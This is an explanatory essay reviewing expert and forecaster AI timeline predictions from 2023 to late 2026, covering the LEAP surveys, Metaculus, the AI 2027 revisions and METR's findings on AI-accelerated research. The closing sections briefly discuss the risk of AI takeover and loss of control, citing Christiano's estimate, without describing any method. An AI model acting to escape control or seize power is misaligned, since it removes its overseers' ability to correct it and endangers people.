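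The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median AGI dates of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, based on forecasts the LEAP panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast the year when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so they had to predict one another's judgement as well as the technology.

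The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If it does, experts put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by those years, which puts the unconditional 50% date in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions do not combine exactly.

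The difference between the 2023 survey's date of 2047 and LEAP's 2050 does not show whether any expert's timeline grew longer, because the two surveys asked different groups about different milestones. The 2023 survey questioned people who had published AI papers, while LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers. HLMI covers physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, while LEAP's AGI excludes physical work and can cost five times as much. LEAP's milestone is easier in these respects, so its later date suggests that the panel is more cautious than the 2023 respondents were, or that LEAP's conditions and definition had a large effect.

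LEAP has one comparison over time that uses the same question and the same people. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These modest increases concern AI's impact rather than the date of AGI, but they suggest that panelists had come to expect faster progress.

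The panel's short-term forecasts have also tended to be too slow. In the same spring wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI model could complete with 80% success would be one that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI reached that milestone about a year after the forecast.

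A later wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's probabilities that AI would cause one depended heavily on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
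|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Unlike those from AI Impacts, these questions have deadlines within the next few decades. They still do not measure loss of control, because terrorists using AI could kill that many people, and AI could take control without killing anyone.

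Calculating an overall risk from the table requires knowing how likely experts think rapid progress is. The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, pointed out that the survey hadn't asked for that probability.

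These are different quantities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Someone else might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%. The critic was right, and the institute corrected its report, according to an update in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, which leaves the probability of rapid progress unknown.

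## Forecasts shorten, lengthen and shorten again

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI and its competitors were getting less than they had hoped from larger training runs. Most earlier progress in language models had come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. People with short timelines had mostly assumed that more pre-training would keep producing better models. The reports were probably right about pre-training, but forecasts soon shortened again because OpenAI had found another way to improve its models.

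OpenAI trained its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Short timelines spread after these models appeared, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes research on AI. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" in two or three. Hassabis and Amodei were forecasting different things, and Altman's statement isn't really a forecast. Company heads see the next models before anyone else does, but they have products to sell. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, they have been more accurate than most about recent progress but still too optimistic.

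The best-known short timeline of 2025 was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, an AI company fully automates its own research in 2027, and its AI systems then design better and better successors. Its authors expected the first big milestone, a superhuman coder, to arrive about a year and a half later than in the scenario, and one of them, Eli Lifland, had a median date of 2030 for it. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a prediction.

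### Why forecasts lengthened

By the second half of 2025 many forecasters were moving their dates later again, partly because the new reasoning training carried over poorly to messy work. Companies had earlier trained models to follow instructions, and that skill had spread surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for. Enthusiasts hoped reasoning would spread the same way. The models became much better at mathematics and code but still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened his own timeline, because it ruled out one plausible route to very fast progress.

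A second reason was that much of the improvement came from letting models think for longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the economics of AI, did the most detailed public analysis of this, and 80,000 Hours put the share at more than two-thirds. Companies could raise thinking time from nothing to a minute, but not from one minute to 100, at least for ordinary use, because the world did not have enough chips. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer. So it looked as if companies could make this jump only once.

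Companies could also spend more on the reinforcement learning itself, but this used computing power very inefficiently. A model makes many attempts at a hard problem, most of which fail, and the only feedback on each is whether the answer was right, even though the reasoning can run to hundreds of pages. Ord estimated that this kind of training might be only a millionth as efficient as pre-training.

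Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, replied that Ord's figure rested on limited data from early models such as o1 and o3, according to 80,000 Hours. It also pointed out that Ord had looked at what models cost at launch, while the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's costs on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-1 fell much faster, from about $4,500 per question in late 2024 to $11 for the same performance a year later. Other researchers objected that efficiency was the wrong thing to measure. Older models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they were given, and reinforcement learning had raised that limit. Its inefficiency would matter little if pre-training could not teach the same skills at all.

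Older doubts also returned. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines had predicted. A new employee improves over the first few months in a job, while a model mostly does not. Sceptics also questioned whether models that could write code would go on to automate AI research, since research involves a lot besides code and gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. An AI company might need a lot of AI help just to maintain its pace.

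### How far the dates moved

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He compared it with his expectations using METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes a human. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had thought a horizon of eight hours at 50% success was possible by then. METR measured GPT-5's at a little over two hours.

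This was still fast progress. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt expected it to double about every 170 days from then on, which would put month-long tasks, at 80% success, four years away. He now thought a very sudden advance less likely, and cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His median date barely moved, as his probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

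The forecasting website Metaculus shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In 2020 its forecasters put AGI about 50 years away.

| Forecast made | 50% date for AGI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 years |
| January 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | About 3.4 years |

During 2025 the forecast date moved 28 months later. Because a year passed in that time, the wait grew by only 16 months, from about 6.5 to 7.8 years. That increase was small compared with the earlier fall of more than 40 years. The most recent date from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* more than reversed the increase.

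80,000 Hours criticises Metaculus's four-condition definition of AGI as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires general robotic abilities, which a system could lack and still do most remote work, but it does not require a system to carry out long projects or make scientific discoveries. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI. They expect AGI much sooner than the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, though the definitions differ.

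### Was there a slowdown?

The data do not support the commentators who went much further than Greenblatt and took GPT-5 as proof that AI progress had more or less stopped. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many models' scores on many tests, and the best available model improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. GPT-5 fell in the middle of the faster trend. 80,000 Hours cautions that there are few data points from 2022 and 2023, so the long-run trend might be a straight line, and that longer thinking time probably explains much of any acceleration. Even if both points are right, progress probably had not stopped.

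Epoch AI also graded forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than most researchers did. Their median forecasts for five tests were mostly close to the actual results, and the ones that missed badly underestimated AI progress.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
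|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap, but not most of it. The revenue is some evidence against the view that models were impressive but not useful.

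Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the test scores no more accurately than those who expected it later, so the results do not show that short timelines are right. A person can predict next year's scores correctly and still think that high scores are a poor measure of how close machines are to doing everything. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree on roughly this point, and a year of accurate test forecasts cannot settle it.

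Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 article that even the long timelines of that year were short by older standards. She recalled that in 2016 an author had needed 8,500 words to justify giving advanced AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. LeCun and Gary Marcus, another well-known sceptic, had once talked about decades, if they expected advanced AI at all. By 2025 they were talking about roughly ten years, which would end at about the same time as Hinton's "good chance" period from April 2025. Experts now disagreed much less about dates, though they still disagreed widely about what current models could do.

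### The AI Futures Project's revision

On 30 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published the *AI Futures Model*, which gave dates three to five years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. The new model extends METR's time-horizon trend to a level that the group guesses would be enough to automate coding. It then adjusts for limits on computing power and staff, and for AI's help with AI research.

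With Lifland's central assumptions, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. He attributed the five years as follows:

- About two years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before that milestone. The old model had ignored the fact that discoveries get harder, and it also had a bug that exaggerated the help from early AI systems.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
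- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from new estimates of other quantities, mainly the time-horizon trend.

Most of the change was therefore a correction of the authors' own method, and little of it was news about AI.

The personal forecasts moved less than the model because Lifland had never fully trusted the old one. When it gave a median of December 2028, he said 2030. The new model gave him late 2030, and he said mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, a similar milestone at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so a two-year shift looks fairly minor. Kokotajlo kept the median the model gave him, late 2029, and still expected events much like those in *AI 2027*, a year or two later.

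The three to five years was the change in a model's date for automating coding, not the change in anyone's personal forecast or a date for losing control. The *Guardian* covered the revision under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", which could easily lead readers to think Kokotajlo had set a date for the end of humanity and then postponed it. In January 2026 the authors added a notice to their post that pointed readers to a clarification of how their forecasts had changed.

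### The reversal in 2026

The longer timelines did not last. In early February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and programmers were finding AI agents far more useful than they had a few months before. 80,000 Hours updated its account of 2025, saying that timelines were suddenly very short again. It was unsure whether the technology was improving faster, since models might simply have become good enough to be worth using.

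The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave more specific reasons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. Unlike the new doubling times, which reflect measurements, this change was a judgement about what the measurements mean.

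| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

For the August forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that does not depend on time horizons. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The starting value is the method's weak point. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study had found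 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low.

In November METR published much better evidence on the same question. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

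Five days later the AI Futures Project cut its timelines sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. In August the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. He had also given a 50% chance that before 2029 there would be a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Now all the authors thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

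The forecasters supported this with several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, and much of that evidence comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be. METR's older measure is not much help either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The forecast holds only if METR's central estimate is roughly right, but that estimate still gives it a real basis, and METR had more access than any earlier outside group whose findings these forecasters used.

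### A dated warning about takeover, and the dissent

None of these milestones is loss of control. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led OpenAI's alignment work, gave a probability for something much closer to it. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He thought full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years.

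Two months later, speaking as a private citizen, he was more specific. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that the risk of AI taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed, in which case he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that, at full speed, the chance of takeover if superintelligence arrived would be well over 30%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that METR's finding and hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month had helped to change his view. His 10% is a rough judgement by one very well-informed person.

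Others who took METR's report seriously gave later dates than the AI Futures Project. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 without a slowdown. He also contributes to METR's research, so he is not an independent check on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also argued that many people were reacting late to what the companies had been saying for months. Erdil's forecasts remained later still. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

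Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree more with the reasoning than with any date. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think slow change in people and organisations will limit how fast it transforms society. They also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended work. In their own tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected.

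The second objection is more serious for the November forecasts, because METR's evidence also came mostly from tasks with clear answers. The same doubt lengthened timelines in 2025. The first objection is less relevant to loss of control. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would delay many of AI's effects, but Christiano worries about systems that become uncontrollable while still inside an AI company's data centre.
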